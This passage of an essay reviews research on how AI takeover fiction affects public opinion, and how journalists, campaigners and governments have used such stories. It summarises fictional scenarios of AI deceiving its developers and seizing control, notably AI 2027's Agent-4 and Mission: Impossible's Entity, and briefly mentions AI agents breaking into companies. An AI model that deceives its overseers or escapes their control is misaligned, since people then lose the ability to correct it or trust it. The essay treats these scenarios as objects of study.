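Many science fiction fans presumably also read and talk about technology. By the study's coefficients, someone who did all three nearly every day would score only about 0.2 points below a similar person who never watched science fiction, because the two tendencies mostly cancel out. The two tendencies also explain very little of the variation in what people thought. Adding them to the model, along with a third interaction between news and conversation, raised the share of variation it explained from 48.5% to 49.3%.

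### Borrowed images and names

Journalists and campaigners often borrow a picture or a name from a film, and two experiments tested the effect. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) ran one inside the March 2020 survey and reported it in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. Everyone read a neutral definition of AI. The researchers then randomly assigned people to read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, that it "could spell the end of humanity", both statements, or neither. They also randomly split people into four picture groups. One group saw Amazon's smart speaker and the Siri logo, another saw two friendly-looking household robots, a third saw a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the villain of a 2015 *Avengers* film, and the fourth saw no picture.

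The pictures had no overall effect on support for AI, and the words had a small one. Average support was 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence, 2.41 among those who read the frightening one and 2.50 among those who read neither. Only the difference between the hopeful and frightening sentences was statistically significant.

Words and pictures together had a larger effect. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who read that AI could end humanity while looking at the film villains, and highest, at 2.70, among those who read the hopeful sentence next to Alexa and Siri. This half-point difference probably exaggerates the effect. The experiment had sixteen combinations with about 120 people in each, and even if none had any effect, the highest and lowest groups would typically differ by about 0.3 points. The overall test found that the effect of the words depended on the picture,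 but the researchers call this interaction small.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether the name "killer robots" increases opposition to autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In a 2018 study, which they describe on the politics site Good Authority, they surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and found that the name made no difference to how many people opposed the weapons. Carpenter had already found that support for a campaign to ban the weapons did not depend on whether its name included "killer robots", and concluded that people fear such machines because the machines are frightening, not because of the label.

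Young and Carpenter also tried priming. They asked half the sample first about the science fiction films and series they had seen and then about autonomous weapons, and reversed the order for the other half. Across the whole sample, the order made no significant difference either. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than others, and their opposition was stronger still if the questions about films came first.

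The films may not have caused the difference between fans and other people, because fans chose to watch them. The extra effect of being reminded of the films is harder to dismiss, because the survey randomly selected who got the film questions first. However, this effect occurred only among the most devoted viewers, and testing several subgroups makes a chance finding more likely. When asked to explain their views in their own words, people gave moral and tactical reasons for not letting machines decide to kill, and few mentioned science fiction.

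The science-fiction fans in Young and Carpenter's study were warier than other people, whereas in Brewer and colleagues' survey, viewing by itself was not associated with either support or opposition. The two findings are compatible, because a person can look forward to household robots and still not want armed ones. Whether science fiction makes people favour "AI" therefore depends on which kind of AI they think of when asked.

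### What a whole film can teach

In the mid-2010s, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed 56 students a full-length film for *Meaning Through Fiction*, which is closer to a visit to the cinema than looking at a picture of Ultron. 29 students watched *Robot and Frank* (2012), about an ageing jewel thief who becomes friends with the robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), in which journalists interview a man who is building a time machine. The researchers assigned the films at random and excluded anyone who already knew either of them.

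The students who had watched the robot film had a clearer idea of what a robot carer would be like, scoring a full point higher on a five-point scale. When they answered the same questions online about two weeks later, the difference was almost as large. This is the best evidence in these studies that a film can leave a lasting picture in viewers' minds. The result is not very surprising, though, because one item asked whether they could name chores that a robot might do for an old person, and they had just watched a robot do them.

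The film made no clear difference to whether the students would use such a robot or want one for their relatives. Those who had seen it scored 0.16 points higher on willingness afterwards and 0.12 points higher two weeks later, but both differences could easily be due to chance. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a real effect of up to about half a point.

Appel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that science fiction can make people more accepting of a technology. They base this on three findings: the film gave students a clearer idea of robots, students with a clearer idea felt more connected to them, and those who felt more connected were more willing to use one. But the researchers assigned only the film at random. The last two findings are correlations, and a student who already liked the idea of robots could have scored high on all three measures. If the film did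 raise willingness in this way, and yet willingness barely changed overall, something else about the film must have put some students off. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer picture of a robot carer may have repelled some of them.

The experiment also gives some evidence about narrative transportation, the theory that absorbed viewers are easier to persuade. The students found both films equally absorbing, and the robot film's effect did not depend on how absorbed each student felt. These results do not support the theory, but the sample is too small to refute it.

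Appel and colleagues also summarise two experiments. In one, by Mara and Appel, people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it. In the other, David Rapp's team put facts in stories and later gave readers a general knowledge quiz. Readers used what they had learned from fantastic stories, but less than what they had learned from stories set in an ordinary world. Viewers may protect themselves in the same way, by treating some of what they see as only science fiction.

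### Factual warnings

Nonfiction warnings seem to change opinions more readily. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (June 2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave one group of Americans excerpts from three published articles about AI's catastrophic risks and social harms. One passage compared AI's power with that of nuclear weapons. The 97 people who passed a reading test answered questions before and after reading the excerpts.

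Readers came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society. The results were about 147,000 times as likely if their views had changed as if they had not. They also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, but that evidence is weaker because the second round asked different questions about testing from the first and always in the same order. The results were inconclusive on whether people might lose control of AI, the opinion one would most expect such a text to change. Readers hardly changed their minds about how much users and developers are to blame when AI does harm, or about whether it will replace human workers.

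The study was mainly designed to test language that describes machines as if they were people. Another 718 participants read neutral articles on chatbots or recommendation systems, such as the one that suggests films on Netflix. Some versions described how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and others described the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions. If the result extends to stronger language, speakers who call AI an "alien being" may be changing their audience's opinions less than their critics fear.

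A live event produced a larger change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk at Harvard University, followed by a two-sided conversation, about whether AI could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The audience's median estimate of the probability of such a disaster, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and the estimates of people who knew least about the subject changed most. Afterwards, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. But people who go to a talk on this subject and already put the danger at 50% are hardly typical of the public, and there was no comparison group that attended a talk on something else.

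No study directly compared fact with fiction, so the results don't show that facts persuade people and fiction doesn't. The articles and the talk made a case about real AI, while a film only needs its viewers to believe in its machines as they watch. A fair comparison would present the same argument in a story and an article of the same length, then question readers of both some weeks later.

### Do takeover stories distract people from present harms?

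Critics often complain that talk of AI takeover draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, the interview study by Chubb, Reed and Cowling, some experts also worried that stories of superintelligence could distract from pressing current issues. One scholar in the arts and humanities pointed out that a vivid thought experiment can make a danger easy to talk about even if it isn't the greatest risk.

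In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint that talk of existential risk draws attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines and opening paragraphs in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the items would differ only in content. Each participant saw either no items or five on one theme: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its present harms, or its benefits. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter. In the third experiment, everyone rated all three.

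In the two experiments that asked about it, the headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms rose slightly in the first experiment. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from those harms came in the second, where people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi had corrected for the number of tests they ran, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

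Whichever headlines they had read, participants also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction are too weak to mobilise the public. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. If campaigners can't get people to act on the risk of extinction, it is unlikely to be crowding out those concerns.

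The experiments used news rather than fiction, but when Hoes announced the results on social media, she wrote that people consistently put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentator on the blog LessWrong called the phrase "totally inappropriate" for serious warnings but accepted the finding, reasoning that any bias Hoes had was against the people her results helped.

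One pattern in the survey by Nader and colleagues fits the distraction theory for fiction. People who found films about AI realistic were less likely to tick job losses or surveillance as concerns. Nader and colleagues suspect this is because films are about killer robots and love affairs, while the news covers jobs and privacy. But the same people were much more optimistic about AI, which would explain their lack of worry even if films hadn't distracted them. The survey was also done in 2020, and the pattern could be different now that far more people have used AI at work.

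Stories could still distract institutions even if they don't distract individuals. A survey respondent can rate every danger ten out of ten, but a minister has to choose which one to fund and a newspaper has to choose what goes on its front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on the risks of treating AI as human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against the simple version of the distraction claim. It leaves open whether talk of existential risk affects funding, regulation and whose expertise governments seek. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. To test whether institutions are distracted, researchers would have to look at budgets and committee agendas, because a public survey couldn't settle it.

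### What no study has measured

None of these studies found that science fiction had turned the general public against AI, but they did find narrower effects. A friendly film gave students a clearer picture of a robot carer, menacing images were associated with lower support when paired with a frightening sentence, and being reminded of films made devoted fans more wary of autonomous weapons. Films seem to affect what people imagine more easily than what they want done, much as *The Day After* made people think about nuclear war without changing the policies they favoured.

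But none of the experiments measured how a takeover film affects its audience. Bingaman and colleagues showed people pictures from such films, and Young and Carpenter asked people to remember the films. Nader's focus groups watched scenes from *Terminator 2* to prompt discussion, not to test the scenes' effect. Appel and colleagues chose a film with a kind robot and warned that a story in which technology punishes human arrogance might have a more negative effect.

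None of these studies measured the effect of watching such stories since childhood. Brewer and colleagues questioned the same adults twice, so any influence from decades of science fiction would already have been part of the adults' starting scores. To measure that influence, researchers would have to record what children watch and question them about AI every few years until they grew up, though the AI they were asked about would have changed by then.

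The outcomes measured are also only loosely related to the most important questions. Support for "developing AI" does not show how likely a person thinks a takeover is, or whether she would recognise a gradual loss of control. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose experiments that simulate a future technology and measure how people behave with it. They think such work is rare because scientists doubt that reactions to an imaginary machine can predict reactions to a real one, and they suggest using more immersive methods to make the results more trustworthy. Researchers could, for instance, have volunteers run a simulated bank in which an AI takes over one decision after another, and test whether having just watched *The Terminator* affects how quickly they notice.

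The effects found in the older surveys may also have depended on the news coverage of the time. In 2020, viewers who followed technology news became more favourable to AI, which Brewer and colleagues attributed to the mostly hopeful coverage. If they are right, the same films could now have the opposite effect on people who have spent the year reading about AI agents breaking into companies.

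## How have journalists, campaigners and governments used takeover stories?

For years, picture editors often illustrated articles about AI with a killer robot because software is hard to photograph. "Every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it," Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute recalled in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*. Although the institute warns about AI risk, Javorsky objected to the image because it suggests a scheming villain, whereas she thinks real AI systems have no malevolence.

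### Robots in the news

Some news outlets have illustrated coverage of diplomatic meetings with robots from film and television. In May 2014, diplomats and experts met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. The Wall Street Journal ran the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN" above a still from *RoboCop*. Reuters used a picture from *The Terminator*, and a few outlets chose Cylons from *Battlestar Galactica*. Charli Carpenter, who attended the meeting, collected these examples in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014). She points out that editors normally choose the headlines and pictures, and that the people who wrote opinion pieces on the subject were often dismayed by the results.

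Robots have since become a smaller part of the coverage, at least in Germany. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues examined 818 pictures from articles about AI that six German newspapers and magazines published in 2019 and in the year after ChatGPT's release. People made up about 45% of everything shown in each period, and were usually the scientists, managers or artists in the story. Robots fell from 16% to 7%, while computers rose from 9% to 13%. The researchers think ChatGPT may have changed journalists' idea of AI from a humanlike robot to a program that anyone can use.

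The number of robots nevertheless rose from about 35 to 67, nearly all of them humanlike, because the six publications printed more than four times as many pictures of AI in the later period. A regular reader would have seen more robots, but among many more pictures of other things.

The German results may not apply elsewhere, because all six publications are serious national titles. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues also summarise an automated study of articles on the website AI Topics. Robots were the most common images in those articles, and became more common between 2015 and 2019. But another study found people in 72% of the *New York Times*'s pictures of AI and 85% of those in *China Daily*.

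Some journalists writing about AI in 2026 made other comparisons. The headline of Kennedy's interview with Geoffrey Hinton mentioned an AI "Chernobyl". Ortutay and Sanders's report on public opinion mentioned *The Terminator* only because a truck driver they interviewed brought it up. Two articles can't establish a trend, and nobody seems to have counted the film comparisons in coverage of the Hugging Face attack.

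### The campaign against killer robots

Campaigners against autonomous weapons had to decide how to handle the films that everyone already associated with their subject. Many scholars had asserted that popular culture affects world politics, but few had watched it happen. Carpenter interviewed leading figures in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and observed its main events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016).

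Reporters were comparing military robots with *The Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* as early as 2007, according to Carpenter's account in Good Authority. When worried scientists asked disarmament groups for help, the groups refused because they feared people would dismiss the issue as science fiction. They did not launch a campaign until April 2013. If Carpenter is right, the films helped to delay the campaign, which contradicts the usual accusation that campaigners used Hollywood to create a scare.

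The campaigners then adopted the name they had been avoiding. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, compared this to advice from *Game of Thrones*, "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor". He preferred to mention science fiction at once and then move on to the real world. Carpenter wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that the campaigners she spoke to had wanted the name mainly to engage the media, and that this seemed to have worked. Her surveys suggested that the name made little difference to public opinion of the weapons.

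Campaigners used different language for different audiences. They used "killer robots" in press releases, but "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control" in reports for governments and military lawyers. Their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. At the Geneva meeting, no campaigner mentioned *The Terminator* or *RoboCop* in the formal debate. The speakers who brought up science fiction were trying to portray the campaigners' case as hype. One expert opened his slides with an image from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective" instead of "demonizing" the weapons.

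Carpenter is sympathetic to the campaign, and her claim that it generally avoided science fiction needs some qualification. Her 2016 study cites two 2014 pieces by Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator: "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", on the campaign's website, and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots", for Human Rights Watch. The campaigners seem to have kept films out of diplomacy but used them when talking to the public.

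### Stories written to persuade

Although the Future of Life Institute disliked seeing the Terminator beside its work, in 2017 it made a frightening short film, *Slaughterbots*, with Stuart Russell. In the film, an executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a face, flies at it and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to murder American politicians, as well as students who have shared a political video. At the end, Russell tells viewers that the technology needed for such weapons already exists and that there is still time to prevent them.

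Campaigners showed *Slaughterbots* at the United Nations in Geneva that November, and it soon had millions of views online. The film's drones do what their owners want, and the danger is that anyone could own them. It is therefore not a takeover story, and it has none of the malevolent machines that Javorsky complained about.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had worked on its autonomous weapons policy, thought *Slaughterbots* was misleading. He argued that governments were unlikely to mass-produce such drones for killing civilians, that defences such as nets and jamming would work against them, and that a treaty would not stop terrorists. Russell and several colleagues replied that one person could launch a vast number of the drones, which would make them weapons of mass destruction, and that nobody had a reliable defence against a large swarm. The film could not settle whether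 its story was plausible, because its makers had left out any defences.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a much longer story, with research notes and forecasts attached. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four others, including the blogger Scott Alexander. In the story, a fictional American company uses AI to speed up its own AI research while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. Its staff discover that their best model, Agent-4, is probably working against them. The story has two endings. In one, the company races on, and the AI deceives everyone and eventually kills nearly all of humanity. In the other, the company slows down and builds a safer system, and a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

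Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* as a story because writing out events month by month exposes gaps that are easy to miss in a general argument. They invited critics to write alternatives. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it, and a video version by the careers charity 80,000 Hours drew millions of viewers.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that the forecast's vivid storytelling made up for thin reasoning about the dates. A physicist who blogs as Titotal examined its mathematics and argued that the shape of the chosen curve produced early dates almost regardless of the data. Kokotajlo's team revised the model and later published longer timelines. Few people who watched the video would have looked at the equations, so the exchange probably did little to change the story's effect on them.

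The Future of Life Institute has also paid for hopeful fiction. It worked with the organisation Hollywood, Health & Society to back the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest, which rewards television scripts about fair uses of AI. According to Scientific American, the first winner is about a murder that shakes a town where AI serves every resident equally.

### Reagan and *WarGames*

The story told most often about a film and AI policy concerns Ronald Reagan. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager called David programs his computer to dial phone numbers in search of other computers. One that answers offers him a game called Global Thermonuclear War. He starts playing without knowing that the computer is at the headquarters of North America's air defences, where officers see the game's Soviet missiles on their screens. The military has recently given this computer control of launching US missiles because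 too many human crews failed to launch them in a drill. The computer continues the game after David stops.

Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened, a date confirmed by the Reagan Library's list of his films. In *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war, the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that Reagan put down his notes at a meeting about nuclear missiles the following Wednesday and retold the plot, while some of the members of Congress present suppressed smiles. Reagan asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether it could really happen. According to Kaplan, Vessey returned a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think".

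Fifteen months after asking the question, Reagan signed the *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (NSDD-145) in 1984. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* presents the film as one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy.

Officials had already been working on the problem for years, so "directly" is too strong. The computer scientist Willis Ware warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared network and roam through it. A classified Defense Department report on computer security, sometimes called the Ware report, followed in February 1970, according to RAND, the research organisation where he worked. By about the end of Jimmy Carter's presidency, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had a centre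 for computer security. Vessey could answer Reagan so quickly because his staff passed the question to Donald Latham, who had worked at the NSA and already knew the answer.

Reagan's directive, NSDD-145, replaced an earlier one, PD-24, and continued programmes begun under it. PD-24 dealt with protecting telecommunications, and NSDD-145 put computers under the same policy.

Part of the film's plot also came from the experts. Kaplan writes that its writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, doubted that a military computer would be open to ordinary telephone lines, so they went to see Ware. Ware, who had helped design the software for the real computer, told them that it was supposed to be closed, but that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left a way in. The film thus brought the president a warning that the computer networks' developers had largely ignored 16 years earlier,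 in 1967.

*WarGames* probably affected how quickly politicians acted. In September 1983 Congressman Dan Glickman opened a hearing on computer security by showing a few minutes of the film. But one witness belonged to a group of young Milwaukee hackers who had recently broken into real computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, so the politicians were also responding to a real case. Glickman's subcommittee published its recommendations in April 1984, five months before NSDD-145. Warren Reed (1985), in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive (NSDD) 145*, reported to the same subcommittee on how well the directive met those recommendations.

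NSDD-145 gave the NSA a leading role in protecting computers, and some members of Congress objected to a spy agency having such power at home. Congress later undid part of the policy with a new law. EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987* explains that the law gave responsibility for unclassified civilian systems to a standards agency and limited the NSA to technical help.

The released text of NSDD-145 does not mention *WarGames*. It is about people breaking into computers and intercepting messages. In the film, officers also nearly lose control by giving a computer the power to launch missiles, but the directive does not address whether the military should do this. If *WarGames* influenced the directive, it did so as a story about hacking, not as a takeover story.

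### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), an AI called the Entity tricks a Russian submarine into sinking itself and then spreads through the world's computer networks. It can fake voices, pictures and data, so spies can no longer trust their equipment. Governments compete to capture and use it, but the agent Ethan Hunt (Tom Cruise) wants to destroy it.

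President Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David before he signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, watched it with him and said that if Biden had not been concerned about AI beforehand, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry*). The words "plenty more" imply that Biden was already concerned.

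Other outlets gave the film a larger role. Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. The A.V. Club's headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission*, implied that his interest began with the film. Both relied on Reed's remark, which supports neither claim.

The order took months of work. Biden's science advisers and his cabinet had each discussed AI at two meetings. In June 2023, before the film reached cinemas, he met civil society groups in San Francisco and told them to take as long as they needed. The White House also obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies that year.

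Most of the things that Reed said alarmed Biden were real. Biden had seen AI-generated pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard that three seconds of a person's voice were enough to fake a whole conversation. According to Boak and O'Brien, the possibility of such fakes led him to prioritise labelling AI-generated material. The order also required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. A film about an AI that fakes voices and sinks submarines might have reinforced either concern, but no part of the order depended on the film. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

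The evidence that a film influenced the president is stronger for Reagan than for Biden. Reagan asked a specific question because of a film, and a general had to find the answer, but nobody has identified anything Biden did differently because of the Entity.

### Frankenstein in the European Parliament

A European Parliament committee began its *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) with Frankenstein's monster, followed by Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Karel Čapek's robot. The report credited Čapek with coining the word "robot", though he said the idea came from his brother Josef. On 16 February 2017, Parliament adopted the resolution the committee had drafted, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which asked the European Commission to propose new laws. The vote was 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary.

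Lawyers found this amusing. In *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017), published by SCL, a British society for technology law, the writer wondered "whether the 19th or the 21st century has inspired the legislator". But the monster appears only in the preamble, as an example of how long people have imagined intelligent machines, and none of the requested rules depend on it.

The European Parliament's resolution also draws on Isaac Asimov's Three Laws, which told robots how to behave. The resolution says the laws must apply to the people who design, make and operate robots, because nobody can turn them into computer code. The Parliament used this to argue that people are responsible. JD Supra reports that members also asked the Commission to consider a European agency for robotics and AI. They asked it to examine, too, whether the most advanced robots might one day have a legal status as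 "electronic persons". The resolution was not binding, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 did not create that status.

American officials still compare AI with fiction. In 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, argued that people should fear a future like George Orwell's *1984* rather than *The Terminator*. He meant that governments might use AI to watch people and control what they read. The warning is fair, but the risk of misuse does not make an AI takeover less likely. A government that relied on AI to watch everyone could also lose control of it.

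### Dismissing a risk as science fiction

The films are just as useful to people who want to dismiss a warning. The AI researcher Andrew Ng said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared the manifestos of three groups with different views of AI risk. One was by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to develop as fast as possible. They found that he links critics' concerns with "outdated dystopian tropes such as Frankenstein or Terminator".

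Andreessen's own list, in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), also includes J. Robert Oppenheimer, a real physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb. H. G. Wells had described "atomic bombs" in a novel in 1914, and anyone who dismissed nuclear weapons in 1940 because they resembled that novel would have been wrong.

A film's existence is evidence against a danger only if writers are more likely to invent stories about unreal dangers than about real ones. If someone would have made *The Terminator* whether or not people could really lose control of AI, the film's existence does not help anyone tell which is true. Yudkowsky made a similar argument about fictional evidence, but he was objecting to people who treated films as evidence that a danger is real. The members of Congress who smiled at Reagan's account of *WarGames* made the opposite mistake of treating a film as a reason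 to doubt the danger.

A forecast's resemblance to a film can still be a reason to doubt its details. If it includes humanlike soldiers with glowing eyes, its author may well have taken them from a film. But doubting that detail is no reason to doubt the more general claim that people will lose control of some AI system.

People who dismiss the risk have better arguments. They can say they are explaining why people believe in AI takeover, not claiming that films disprove it. If someone expects a takeover only because of *The Terminator*, pointing this out does remove their reason. It is not an argument against people who base their expectation on how developers train models or on what the agents did at Hugging Face.

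Critics can also argue that precautions do harm. Andreessen believes that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, so he wants more than a frightening possibility before accepting a delay. Oldenburg and Papyshev worry that warnings of extinction lead governments to concentrate on distant dangers and leave decisions to experts, although AI is already in use in policing, health care and finance. Both objections are about what governments should do, so someone could accept either and still think that the danger is real.

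Another reply is that people have predicted a machine takeover since Butler's time and it has not happened. That is a reason to distrust confident dates, but not to delay precautions until the danger arrives. When Ware warned about computer networks in 1967, the chief scientist of the network that became the internet asked that his team not be required to add security. He said the Russians would need decades to build anything similar. Kaplan writes that the scientist was right, but that by the time the Russians could break in, Americans had built vast networks with no security at all.
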